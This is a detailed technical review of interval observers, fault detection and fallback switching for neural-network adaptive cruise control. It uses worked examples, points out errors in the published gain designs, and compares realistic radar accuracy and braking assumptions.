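Xiang's equations assume exact readings. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, adds noise n to the readings and a disturbance w to the motion, both with known limits. The model also moves in time steps, as software in a car does:

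x_next = A·x + F + w

y = C·x + n

F is the network's contribution, and A now describes one whole step instead of a rate of change. Lan's observer uses a single gain L for both copies. Because the reading y contains the noise, the term L·y does too, and each copy must allow for the worst case. Splitting L into positive and negative entries, as with the network's weights, gives

x_up,next = (A − L·C)·x_up + F_up + L·y − L_pos·n_low − L_neg·n_up + w_up

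x_low,next = (A − L·C)·x_low + F_low + L·y − L_pos·n_up − L_neg·n_low + w_low

The sign condition is stricter here because the equations give the next error instead of the error's rate of change. Every entry of A − L·C, including those on the diagonal, must be zero or positive.

Subtracting the lower copy from the upper one gives the width δ of the bounds:

δ_next = (A − L·C)·δ + δF + |L|·δn + δw

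Here δF, δn and δw are the widths of the ranges for the network, the noise and the disturbance, and |L| contains the absolute values of the gains. A larger gain forgets old uncertainty sooner but lets in more noise. With a single variable and g = A − L·C between 0 and 1, the width settles at

(δF + |L|·δn + δw)/(1 − g)

Take the lead car's speed, with a reading every 0.1 seconds that is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s either way, so δn = 0.2. Ignoring the actuator lag, an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s² changes the speed by −0.3 to 0.2 m/s per step, so δw = 0.5. With A = C = 1 and no network term, the result is:

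| Gain L | g | Steady width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 m/s |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 m/s |

A gain above 1 would make g negative and break the sign condition. Even the best gain gives bounds wider than the 0.2 m/s range from a single reading, because the observer predicts each speed from the previous reading. Once the new reading arrives, a monitor can keep only the values that agree with both the prediction and the reading, so the width is at most 0.2 m/s. The monitor can also use the prediction to warn of trouble one step ahead and to detect a faulty sensor when a reading falls outside the predicted range.

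With several variables, Lan chooses the gain by minimising a number γ. If ξ stands for the three uncertain widths δF, δn and δw taken together, and the bounds start with zero width, the design guarantees that

sum of δ² over all steps ≤ γ² · sum of ξ² over all steps

To prove this, Lan again gives each variable a positive weight and lets V be the weighted sum of the squared widths. The gain must satisfy

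V_next − V + δ² − γ²·ξ² < 0

at every step. Adding up these inequalities cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves the guarantee. Inserting the equation for δ_next turns the condition into a matrix inequality, which requires a symmetric matrix containing the unknowns to have only positive eigenvalues. Software solves such problems as semidefinite programs, which take more work than linear programs, but engineers again do this only once.

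The soundness proof needs every entry of L_pos to be zero or positive and every entry of L_neg to be zero or negative, but neither Lan nor Lan and colleagues, who reuse the design, list this among the constraints. Unless the engineer adds this constraint, a solver can return an invalid split that understates the effect of noise.

Lan applied the observer to a discrete version of Xiang's two-variable example and obtained narrower bounds than Xiang's method did. The comparison is hard to interpret because Lan measured both variables, while Xiang measured only x₂.

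Another weakness is that the design treats δF as an outside disturbance, even though the observer computes the range of the network's inputs from its own state bounds. Wider state bounds widen δF, which widens the state bounds again. Limiting the network's output, for example to commands between −3 and 2 m/s², keeps this loop from growing forever, but the bounds could still become too wide to use.

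For the present time step, the monitor can often compute the network's command exactly instead of bounding it. The controller acts on the noisy readings, so a monitor that receives the same readings can run the network once to get the same command. The monitor still needs bounds when the network uses quantities that the monitor does not receive, or when the monitor looks several steps ahead to readings that do not exist yet. Bounds also help detect a faulty actuator, because the monitor can check whether the applied command lies in the range that the network could have produced.

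### Tighter bounds by mixed-integer optimisation

Lan and colleagues replace the auxiliary networks with an optimisation problem that keeps track of the links between neurons. It applies to ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with weighted sum s and output z is either active, with z = s, or inactive, with z = 0. If s lies between l and h, with l at most zero and h at least zero, four inequalities and a variable σ that can only be 0 or 1 describe both cases:

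z ≥ s

z ≥ 0

z ≤ σ·h

z ≤ s − (1 − σ)·l

If σ = 1, the first and last inequalities force z = s. If σ = 0, the second and third force z = 0. The solver then searches all permitted inputs and all combinations of σ for the smallest output, and again for the largest. This is a mixed-integer problem because σ must be an integer and the other variables need not be.

In the example with two identical neurons, the constraints make both outputs equal to x, so the computed interval for their difference shrinks from [−1, 1] to the single value 0.

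These bounds take time to compute. The controller that Lan and colleagues tested has three hidden layers of ten neurons, so its neurons can be active or inactive in up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them by discarding whole groups that cannot contain the optimum. Solving all the problems for one time step took 0.006 seconds on average, which is 6% of the 0.1-second step. But a monitor has to finish within every step, and the average does not show how long the slowest one took. In the worst case, the time roughly doubles with each neuron that could be either active or inactive. If time runs out, the monitor can fall back on the auxiliary networks, whose bounds are wider but still sound.

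Lan and colleagues call their bounds the tightest for the network, which is true for a given range of each input. But separate ranges don't capture some of the relationships between inputs. The relative speed is v_l − v_e, so at a given lead-car speed, a higher ego speed means a lower relative speed. The optimisation still allows both to take their highest values at once.

The same study also fills a gap in Xiang's design, which assumes that bounds on the nonlinear term f exist but gives no general way to find them. Lan and colleagues adapt OVERT, an existing method that encloses a curve between straight lines. For the curve v², with v between 20 and 30 m/s, the straight line through the two endpoints, 50v − 600, lies above the curve, and the tangent at 25 m/s, 50v − 625, lies below it. Dividing the range into smaller pieces brings the lines closer together.

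This precision is hardly needed for the two-car model. Cars in the simulation do not reverse, so v² increases with v, and the monitor can bound the friction term by evaluating it only at the lowest and highest speeds. If the ego car's speed lies between 29 and 31 m/s, the friction term lies between 0.084 and 0.096 m/s², a range of 0.012 m/s² compared with 5 m/s² for the lead driver's command. The method would matter more for a model with strongly curved terms, such as tyre forces near the limit of grip.

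### Including the network in the gain design

A controller that uses unmeasured quantities creates the feedback loop described above, in which wide state bounds widen the network's bounds and vice versa. In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues, including Xiang, choose gains that account for this loop.

They use a fact about the slope of activation functions. For any two inputs to tanh, the change in the output, Δφ, has the same sign as the change in the input, Δs, and is never larger. This gives a quadratic constraint:

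Δφ·(Δs − Δφ) ≥ 0

For example, with inputs 0 and 1, Δφ is 0.76 and the product is 0.18. Each hidden neuron contributes one such inequality for the lower copy and one for the upper copy. Wang and colleagues add these inequalities and the network's weights to a stability condition similar to Lan's. If the resulting matrix inequality has a solution, the gains keep the bounds from drifting apart with this particular network in the loop.

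The constraint allows any function whose slope lies between 0 and 1, not only tanh, so the method may fail to find gains for a network even when gains exist that would keep the bounds together. The constraint can be stricter if the inputs are limited to a smaller range. For inputs between −2 and 2, lines from the origin to points on the tanh curve have slopes of at least 0.48. Wang and colleagues use the looser constraint because they want the observer to work for every input.

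The matrix also grows with the network. The test controller has ten hidden neurons and four state variables, which gives a matrix with 46 rows. A thousand hidden neurons would give more than 2,000 rows. Engineers solve the inequality before the car drives, so a larger matrix does not slow the monitor, but it limits the size of the network. While the car drives, the observer still relies on the auxiliary networks, so better gains do not remove the looseness inside the network.

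Wang and colleagues tested the design on steering instead of cruise control. In their simulation, a car travelled at 30 m/s around a bend with a radius of 400 m while a network set the angle of the front wheels. The state variables were the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading error and the rates at which these two changed. All four stayed within their bounds throughout the 10-second simulation. The test assumed exact measurements and covered a single run, so it illustrates the proof but provides little evidence about real cars.

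### Cost and tightness compared

| Design | Calculation at each step | Calculation beforehand | Allows for noise? | Bounds on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang | Two auxiliary networks | Linear programs | No | Loose, but exact if the network uses only exact readings |
| Lan | Two auxiliary networks | One semidefinite program | Yes | Loose |
| Lan and colleagues | Two mixed-integer problems per network output | One semidefinite program | Yes | Tightest for given input ranges; ReLU only |
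| Wang and colleagues | Two auxiliary networks | Matrix inequality that grows with the network | No | Loose |

Lan and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two ways to bound a network. In their cruise-control simulation, optimisation gave much tighter bounds on the network's output and on the ego car's speed and acceleration, but it made little difference to the other quantities. This is consistent with the equations, in which the network commands only the ego car. No method for bounding the network can reduce the uncertainty about the lead driver, which is often the larger problem.

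### Observers from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mainly tried to remove the sign condition. One way is to split A − L·C into positive and negative entries, as the auxiliary networks split the weights, and multiply each negative entry by the opposite bound. The bounds are then sound whatever the signs of the entries. *Optimal Dynamic Control of Bounded Jacobian Discrete-Time Systems via Interval Observers* (2025) takes this approach for discrete-time systems.

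A drawback of the splitting is that the width of the bounds depends on the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, and it can grow even when the errors of an ordinary observer with the same gain would shrink. For the lead car, for example, gains of 28 on speed and 144 on acceleration make an ordinary observer's errors die out quickly, but two copies with the split matrix would drift apart without limit.

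*Time-Invariant Polytopic and Interval Observers for Uncertain Linear Systems via Non-Square Transformation* (Zhu, Pati and Yong, 2025) solves this problem by changing the variables first. In the lead-car example, suitable variables are a_l − 8·v_l and a_l − 18·v_l. Their errors do not influence each other, so the off-diagonal entries that caused the problem are gone. When the errors oscillate as they shrink, the method may need additional variables. For example, a pair of errors that decays at a rate of 1 per second while oscillating at 2 radians per second needs four variables instead of two.

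Zhu and colleagues prove that their observer works for every linear system that is detectable, which means that any error the sensors can't detect dies out by itself. The two-car model with absolute positions does not meet this condition, because an equal error in both cars' positions never dies out. Engineers can avoid the problem by using the gap between the cars as a state variable instead of the two positions.

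Using the gap also gives tighter bounds. If the lead car's position is between 49 and 51 m and the ego car's is between 9 and 11 m, subtracting the bounds gives a gap of 38 to 42 m, even if the radar has measured exactly 40 m. Separate bounds on each position don't capture the link between them. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) reviews observers that capture such links with more flexible shapes, such as zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat faces). An observer has to enlarge its set at every step to allow for a disturbance. With zonotopes, the computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of state variables, but it can double with each additional variable if the observer describes a general flat-sided shape by its faces.

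Holzinger and Althoff divide these observers into three families. Some predict a set of states and remove those that contradict the new sensor reading. Others pass a set through an ordinary observer's equation. Interval observers compute a lower and an upper bound separately. Holzinger and Althoff know of no pure interval observer for general nonlinear systems in discrete time; the existing ones also use the readings to tighten their bounds. The two-car model is an easier case because it is linear apart from the network and a small friction term. *Robust Output-Feedback MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Applications to Robotic Exploration* (2025) proves that, under its own assumptions, an interval observer for a nonlinear system always contains the true state and keeps its bounds within a finite distance of each other. A controller then uses the bounds to plan a robot's movements.

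All of these designs need the equations of motion. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) removes this requirement for part of the model by using neural networks inside the observer to learn the unknown terms while the system runs. In a simulation with several connected observers, the bounds after an initial period were more than ten times narrower with the learned terms than without them.

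## What did these monitors do in simulated cruise control?

Xiang, Lan, and Lan and colleagues each ran a monitor on the two-car model and reported that its bounds contained the true positions, speeds and accelerations. Lan's monitor also triggered braking that prevented a crash. Both later studies used the bounds to look for faults. But the simulated sensors were perfect or nearly perfect, and each study shows only a few drives.

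### What the simulated cars measured

| | Xiang | Lan | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Gap, relative speed, ego speed | Position, speed and acceleration of both cars | Gap, relative speed, ego speed, ego position |
| Largest sensor error | None | 0.001 in each unit | 0.001 in each unit |
| Time step | None (continuous time) | 0.05 s | 0.1 s |
| Safety property checked | None | Gap above 5 m | None |
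| Faults tested | None | Nine, in the lead car's data | One in the actuator, two in the lead car's data |

Lan's monitor has the easiest task, because a sensor also measures every quantity it bounds. The lead car has to send its position, speed and acceleration over a radio link, which ordinary adaptive cruise control does not have. Lan and colleagues drop the acceleration readings, but their ego car still measures its absolute position on the road to within a millimetre.

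Lan reuses Xiang's controller but describes it as having one hidden layer of 20 neurons, whereas Xiang writes "2×20". Both later studies start with bounds that are 1 m, 1 m/s and 1 m/s² above and below the true values.

### What bounds add to exact readings

In a 100-second simulation, the bounds from Xiang's observer contained all six state variables throughout. The study did not compare the bounds with any safety property, so it does not show how a monitor would use them.

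In this setup, a monitor can check a distance rule with simple arithmetic and does not need the bounds, because the ego car measures the gap, its own speed and the relative speed exactly. Adding the two speeds gives the lead car's speed. For example, if the readings are 60 m, 30 m/s and −5 m/s, the lead car is travelling at 25 m/s. If both cars can brake at 3 m/s², the braking-distance rule without a delay requires a gap of 45.8 m, so the ego car is safe by that rule.

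An observer is more useful when readings are noisy, when the monitor has to predict future states, when a sensor may be faulty, or when a quantity has no sensor. Only the last condition applies to Xiang's test, where no sensor measures either car's acceleration.

The observer solves this problem for the ego car because both copies of the model use the same command and the actuator lag removes the initial error. An error of 1 m/s² shrinks to 0.01 m/s² in 2.3 seconds. Knowing the car's acceleration matters for braking because, at 30 m/s, an ego car still accelerating at 2 m/s² when the brake command arrives needs about 10 m more to stop than one at steady speed. An accelerometer in the ego car would provide the same information.

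The lead car's acceleration would be more useful to know, because the ego car cannot measure it directly. In the two-car model, a lead car at 30 m/s that receives a command to brake at 3 m/s² stops after 150 m if it is already braking that hard, but needs 175 m if it is still accelerating at 2 m/s². Without the acceleration, a monitor must use the 150 m figure, which can add up to 25 m to the required gap. Xiang's observer does not reduce this extra gap, because its bounds on the lead car's acceleration stay at the assumed range of −3 to 2 m/s².

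### Why the position bounds cannot shrink

Xiang states that the gains for the cruise-control example come from a linear program. That program has no solution with the matrices printed in the paper, as a reader can check by hand.

The state is x = (p_l, v_l, a_l, p_e, v_e, a_e). Take the direction s = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which moves both cars forward by 1 m and changes nothing else. The first and fourth columns of A contain only zeros, so A·s = 0. The readings are the ego speed, the gap and the relative speed, so C·s = (0, 1 − 1, 0) = 0. It follows that

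(A − L·C)·s = 0

for every gain L. No correction can reduce an error that both positions share.

Corollary 1, which Xiang applies here, requires more than that. An error in any single variable must make V, the weighted sum of the errors, fall. Let g be the sum of the six gains that act on the gap reading, each multiplied by the weight of the variable it corrects. A 1 m error in the lead car's position changes V at the rate −g, and a 1 m error in the ego car's position changes it at the rate +g. The corollary requires both rates to be negative, which is impossible.

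The bounds can still be sound, because soundness depends only on the sign condition. Even gains of zero satisfy that condition here, since A has no negative entries off its diagonal. But the proof that the bounds close in on the true state fails. If both lower position bounds start 1 m too low, they stay at least 1 m too low for the whole drive. The paper doesn't give the gains for this example, so readers can't tell which ones produced the plotted bounds.

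None of this affects the gap, because moving both cars forward by the same distance leaves p_l − p_e unchanged, and the radar measures the gap directly. If the gap replaces the two positions as a state variable, exact readings are available to correct the gap and both speeds, so their errors can shrink at any chosen rate k. An error of 1 m/s² in either acceleration adds 1 to the rate of change of a speed error and subtracts 2 from the acceleration error's own rate of change. With all weights equal to 1, V therefore falls for an error in any of the five remaining variables, as the corollary requires. Lan and colleagues instead avoid the problem by adding a sensor for the ego car's position.

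### Finding faulty readings

Lan tested whether the monitor detects readings outside their predicted range by adding constant errors to the data that the lead car sends. The errors began 200, 210 and 220 seconds into the drive, with a different size each time. The monitor detected all the position faults, two of the three speed faults and none of the acceleration faults.

These results follow from the bounds on the lead car's acceleration, which Lan reports as −3 to 2 m/s² throughout. In one step of 0.05 seconds, such a car can lose at most 0.15 m/s or gain at most 0.10 m/s. If it is in fact holding its speed, a reading that jumps upwards by less than 0.10 m/s stays inside the predicted range. The same calculation gives the limits for the other readings:

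| Faulty reading | Errors tested | Errors found | Smallest error the monitor can find | The same limit if it used the acceleration reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | All three | 0.005 m | 0.0005 m |
| Speed | 0.09, 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| Acceleration | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² | None | Above 2 or below −3 m/s² | Above 0.2 or below −0.3 m/s² |

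The limits in the table assume a lead car at constant speed and leave out the sensor noise, which adds about 0.002 to each.

The last column matters because Lan's car has an acceleration reading, and the paper lists a gain of 0.9 for it. With that gain, the predicted acceleration would lie between 0.3 m/s² below and 0.2 m/s² above 0.9 times the latest reading. This range is 0.5 m/s² wide, a tenth of the reported one, and the monitor would have found all nine faults. The equations give exactly the reported range when the gain on acceleration is zero. The simulation therefore probably ignored the acceleration readings, so the missed faults are weak evidence of what an interval observer can find.

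More seriously, the monitor detects jumps but not lasting errors. The observer's printed gain for position is 1, so each prediction starts from the latest reading. After a false reading, the next prediction contains the same error and matches the next false reading, so the alarm lasts for one step.

A sensor that drifts slowly may never trigger an alarm. The monitor accepts a false change of up to 0.005 m per step, or 0.1 m/s. If the lead car's reported position drifted forward at 0.09 m/s, the ego car would overestimate the gap by 5 m after 56 seconds without any alarm. Lan acknowledges that small faults can stay inside the predicted range and suggests combining the observer with a method that estimates the fault.

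### Noise terms that cancel

The same printed gains violate the condition missing from Lan's theorem. Lan writes the gain as L = L⁺ − L⁻, and neither part may have a negative entry. To allow for noise n between n_low and n_up, the upper copy of the model adds the margin

−L⁺·n_low + L⁻·n_up

For each position and speed, the paper gives L⁺ = 0.5 and L⁻ = −0.5. Their difference is the gain, L = 1. With noise between −0.001 and 0.001, the margin is

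0.5·0.001 − 0.5·0.001 = 0

The observer thus has no margin for noise. A gain of 1 should be split into L⁺ = 1 and L⁻ = 0, which gives a margin of 0.001. Without this margin, a position reading that is 0.001 m too low can pull the upper bound below the true position. The printed gains for Lan's smaller two-variable example have the same defect.

A margin that is a millimetre too small makes no difference to a following car, but the shortfall grows with the noise in the readings. If the readings could be wrong by 0.4 m, the bounds could be wrong by about 0.4 m too, and the monitor would no longer provide the guarantee that engineers installed it for.

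The simplest repair is to recalculate the two parts after the solver has found L:

L⁺ = max(0, L)

L⁻ = L⁺ − L

Both formulas apply entry by entry, which is how Lan's own list of notation defines the split. Splitting the gain this way makes the bounds sound without changing the gain itself. A better repair is to require both parts to be non-negative while the solver is choosing the gain. The optimisation measures the effect of noise by L⁺ + L⁻, which is zero in the printed solution, so noise carries no penalty and nothing pushes the solver towards a smaller gain.

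Lan and colleagues, whose theorem omits the same condition, print no gains, so it is unclear whether the error affected their simulation.

### Faults in the actuator and the radio link

Lan and colleagues tested a fault between the controller and the engine by adding to the network's command an error that swung between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s² every four seconds. The monitor compares the command that the car applies with the bounds on the network's output. The optimised bounds were narrow enough to expose the fault, but the auxiliary networks gave wider bounds, and the faulty command stayed inside them.

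This is the clearest practical benefit of tighter bounds in the three studies, although a monitor that can compute the network's exact command would find the fault without bounds.

The other two faults affected data from the lead car, which the ego car uses to work out the gap and the relative speed. In one test, the reported position swung by up to 5 m in either direction every ten seconds. In the other, the reported speed swung by up to 1 m/s. Neither fault pushed the command outside its bounds, whichever way the bounds were computed. Lan and colleagues explain that a network can turn a large input error into a small change in its output. This is worrying because a controller that barely reacts to a 5 m error in the gap may also barely react to a real change of 5 m.

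A second check, which compares the gap with its predicted range, did detect both faults. The two methods for bounding the network performed equally well on this check. This makes sense because, over a single step, the gap depends mainly on the two cars' speeds. A 1 m/s error in the lead car's speed shifts the predicted gap by 0.1 m in one step, a hundred times the assumed noise.

The false position changes by up to 0.3 m per step as it passes through zero but hardly changes near its peaks, where the error is 5 m. So if the observer follows its readings as closely as Lan's does, the check is least sensitive when the error is largest. A monitor would have to store an earlier alarm rather than accept the data again as soon as the readings look consistent.

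Lan mentions cyberattacks as a possible source of such errors, as do Lan and colleagues. *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026) addresses false data injection (FDI), in which an attacker alters the data that a system receives. Its observer computes a lower and an upper bound on the lead car's position, and the following car uses the midpoint as its estimate. The bounds are therefore part of the control loop, whereas the earlier studies used them only to raise alarms and trigger braking.

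### Was the 5 m alarm early enough?

Lan's last test is the only one in which a monitor changed how the car drove. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the lower bound on the gap, predicted one step ahead, was 5 m or less. Each alarm triggered a command for the ego car to brake at 3 m/s². This happened about 21, 66 and 69 seconds into an 80-second drive, and the cars did not collide, whereas they crashed without the alarm.

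The alarm came late by the controller's own standard. The network is supposed to keep a gap of 10 m plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds, so it had already failed by the time the gap reached 5 m. The paper does not describe what the lead car did or explain why the network came so close. Emergency braking did not solve the underlying problem, since the network let the gap shrink again each time it regained control, which led to two more alarms.

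Whether 5 m is enough depends on the closing speed c, the speed at which the ego car approaches the lead car. If the lead car holds its speed and the ego car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by c²/6 before the speeds match. The alarm therefore prevents a collision only if

c²/6 < 5 m

which means a closing speed below 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the ego car would need 16.7 m. With only 5 m, it would hit the lead car while still closing at 8.4 m/s.

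The actuator lag lowers the limit further. If the ego car is neither speeding up nor slowing down when the alarm comes, the gap shrinks by approximately

c²/6 + c/2 − 0.375

and the highest safe closing speed is 4.4 m/s, or about 16 km/h. An ego car that is still accelerating has even less room.

The ego car needs a larger gap if the lead car is also braking. If both cars start at the same speed, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car at 3 m/s², a 5 m gap is enough only up to 6.9 m/s (25 km/h), even without the lag. The braking worked in Lan's drive, so the drive must have stayed within the limits that applied to it. At motorway speeds, an alarm at a fixed 5 m would usually come too late. An alarm based on the braking-distance rule would use the same bounds and come earlier as the closing speed rose.

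The observer contributed little to this alarm. Looking one step ahead gives 0.05 seconds of warning, in which a car closing at 5 m/s covers 0.25 m. With a millimetre of noise, the lower bound on the gap is within about 3 cm of the true value once the bounds have settled. A program that compared the measured gap with 5.3 m would have braked at almost the same moments.

### Realistic radar errors

The assumed sensor error of 0.001 is far smaller than the errors of automotive radar. AUMOVIO's *ARS 408-21 long range radar sensor 77 GHz* (2025), the data sheet for a radar made for vehicles and industry, lists a distance accuracy of ±0.10 m at near range and ±0.40 m at far range, and a speed accuracy of ±0.1 km/h (about 0.03 m/s).

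Errors in traffic can be larger. Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*, recorded 15 minutes of motorway driving with the factory radar of a 2019 sport utility vehicle and compared its readings with those from GPS receivers in both cars. The standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their typical size, was 0.70 m for the gap and 0.20 m/s for the relative speed. Some of this error comes from the GPS receivers, which are accurate only to within a metre.

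| Quantity | Error limit in the simulations | AUMOVIO's stated accuracy | Typical difference from GPS on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.001 m | 0.10 to 0.40 m | 0.70 m |
| Speed | 0.001 m/s | 0.03 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Realistic sensor errors would hide most of the faults that Lan's monitor found. If any distance reading can be off by 0.4 m, two consecutive readings of an unchanged gap can differ by 0.8 m. The monitor has to allow that difference, so it could miss the start of a 0.5 m error. With AUMOVIO's speed accuracy, a speed fault would have to be at least about 0.16 m/s, rather than 0.10 m/s, for the monitor to reliably distinguish it from noise around an accurate reading, so the monitor could also miss the 0.12 m/s fault.

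Radar noise does much less harm to the distance check. Suppose the errors stay within 2.1 m for the gap and 0.6 m/s for the relative speed, which are three times the standard deviations that Wang, Gunter and colleagues found. With both cars at 30 m/s and a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s², the monitor would have to add about 4.3 m to the 93.75 m gap that the braking-distance rule requires for an ego car braking at 3 m/s².

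### A lead car that brakes harder than assumed

The assumption about the lead car's brakes matters more than the sensor noise. All three simulations limit the lead car's braking to 3 m/s², but consumer tests already exceed that. In *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol from the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, the ego car drives at 55 km/h behind a lead car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h. Euro NCAP assesses how the cruise control performs with braking of up to 5 m/s², plus a small tolerance.

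If both cars start braking at the same moment in that test, the ego car needs a gap of 14.8 m to avoid a crash under the simulations' braking limit of 3 m/s², but only about 1 m under the 5 m/s² limit that Euro NCAP allows.

Hard braking would also cause false alarms in Lan's fault detection. The observer predicts that the lead car loses at most 0.15 m/s per step. A car braking at 8 m/s² loses 0.4 m/s per step, so correct readings of its speed fall outside the predicted range, and the monitor reports a faulty sensor. In the two-car model, this would happen about a quarter of a second after the lead driver brakes. A car designed to ignore sensors flagged as faulty would then discard correct speed readings while the lead car is braking hard.

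The wrong assumption makes almost no difference to the predicted gap one step ahead, because the cars hardly move in 0.05 seconds. Over two seconds, a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² ends up 10 m further back than the observer's worst case. A monitor that predicts far enough ahead to give a useful warning therefore depends most on this assumption.

### How often would a monitor be wrong?

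None of the studies gives a false-alarm rate or counts alarms during ordinary driving. Lan tested each of the nine sensor errors once and the 5 m alarm in one drive. Lan and colleagues tested three faults once each. None of the studies repeated the drives with different starting gaps, lead drivers or noise. The claim that the bounds always hold rests on the proofs, and one successful simulation adds little support for a proof or its assumptions.

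If those assumptions hold, a correct observer cannot report a fault in a working sensor, because all of that sensor's readings lie inside the predicted range. A distance alarm can still be false, and wider bounds make this more likely.

The radar data illustrate the trade-off. Suppose engineers set the error limit for the gap at three standard deviations, or 2.1 m. A reading of 7.1 m then triggers the 5 m alarm, although the true gap could be as large as 9.2 m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about one reading in 370 will still be off by more than 2.1 m. With a new reading every 72 milliseconds, as in AUMOVIO's radar, that happens about once every 27 seconds.

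With a limit of five standard deviations, or 3.5 m, such a reading would occur only about once in 35 hours. But the alarm could then sound at true gaps of up to 12 m, so a car stopped in a queue at its intended distance of 10 m could set it off.

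## What should the car do when a bound signals danger?

When a monitor's bounds no longer guarantee safety, the car can warn the driver, hand control to a simpler controller, or correct the learned controller's command. These responses require different following gaps. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s². A driver who hears a buzzer, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard needs a gap of 45 m. Automatic braking that starts at once but reaches only 3 m/s² needs 93.75 m. A warning can therefore come later than gentle automatic braking, but only if the driver is attentive enough to react within about 3.1 seconds.

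### When to switch to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance but unverified controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified fallback controller. A decision module chooses between them at every step. Safety depends only on the fallback and the decision module, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof.

The module has to switch while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Checking the present state is not enough, because the network will drive for one more step before the module can intervene again. *Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (2023) describes a test that covers this extra step:

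1. Simulate the ego car under the proposed command for one step, and then under emergency braking until it stands still.
2. Simulate a lead car that brakes as hard as possible from the beginning of that step.
3. If the cars do not touch, apply the proposed command. Otherwise, start the emergency braking that passed the test one step earlier.

Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek (2021), in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, prove by induction that such a test keeps the car safe. The system can engage only if a safe emergency stop exists. At each later step, the car follows the new command only if it passes the test, meaning that a safe stop will still exist afterwards. Otherwise, the car carries out the safe stop it already has.

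If both cars brake at constant rates, the test becomes a short formula. The distance to spare under the braking-distance rule is m = d + v_l²/(2β_l) − v_e²/(2β_e). An acceleration a that lasts for T seconds uses up

(1 + a/β_e)·(v_e·T + ½·a·T²)

of it, which is the expression from Prebet and colleagues' proof. The command passes if m is at least this large. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a speed of 30 m/s and a fallback that brakes at 3 m/s², holding the speed uses up 3 m and accelerating at 2 m/s² uses up 5 m. Braking at 3 m/s² uses up nothing, so the fallback itself passes whenever m is not negative.

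As with the invariant set, the module only has to check the worst corner of the state bounds, where the gap is smallest, the ego speed is highest and the lead speed is lowest. Suppose the bounds put the gap between 102 and 104 m and both speeds between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², the worst corner leaves 1.3 m to spare, and the module must reject any command milder than braking at about 1.7 m/s². But if the true gap is 103 m and both true speeds are 30 m/s, the car has more than 9 m to spare and could safely accelerate at 2 m/s². Only tighter bounds or a milder assumption about the lead car's braking would prevent this needless braking.

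A monitor also needs a rule for what its sensors cannot detect. Althoff and colleagues assume that a stationary car may be just beyond the sensor range, which they set at 200 m, and limit the ego car's speed so that it can stop within that distance. For a car that brakes at only 3 m/s², the limit would be 34.6 m/s (125 km/h), ignoring actuator lag.

When a sensor's error has no guaranteed limit, one proposal is to use intervals of four standard deviations. If errors are independent and normally distributed, about one reading in 16,000 would still fall outside the interval, or one every 26 minutes at ten readings a second. The guarantee is then probabilistic, as it is in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026), which uses statistical bounds in a safety filter.

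### A fallback can be wrong too

The induction proof assumes that the fallback brakes as planned. Real brakes deviate from the command, so Althoff and colleagues subtract 0.75 m/s² from the braking they rely on. They took this figure from more than 50 runs of a detailed brake simulation, and a real car would need its own driving tests. At 30 m/s, the correction increases the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 10 m/s² from 45 to 48.6 m. It matters more for a car that brakes at 3 m/s², whose stopping distance grows from 150 to 200 m.

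A wet road can cause a larger error. If engineers assume braking of 8 m/s² and the tyres deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 m to stop instead of 56.25 m. The decision module would then switch too late for the fallback to stop the car in time.

Perception errors can make both controllers fail at once. If a camera overestimates the gap by more than the bounds allow for, the decision module may switch to the fallback too late, however well engineers have verified it. If the camera detects a lead car that is not there, the module triggers emergency braking on an empty road.

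### Comfort, cut-ins and the car behind

Switching can make a car alternate between accelerating and braking, which engineers call chattering. Lan's simulated car braked three times in one drive because the network made the same mistake each time it regained control.

Magdici and Althoff reduce the discomfort in *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles* by engaging the emergency manoeuvre gradually. In the later version by Althoff and colleagues, braking starts gently and becomes harder along a fixed profile. At every step, the module searches for a new safe command that would let the car leave the manoeuvre. Most threats clear before the car reaches full braking. But the gentle start lengthens the stop, and the switching test has to include the extra distance. For example, braking that builds up evenly to 10 m/s² over one second adds 14.6 m to a stop from 30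 m/s.

Hard braking also endangers the car behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the driver behind would need a 45 m gap to avoid a collision, so the cars collide. If the ego car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 5.4 m. A monitor that checks only the gap ahead treats both manoeuvres as equally safe.

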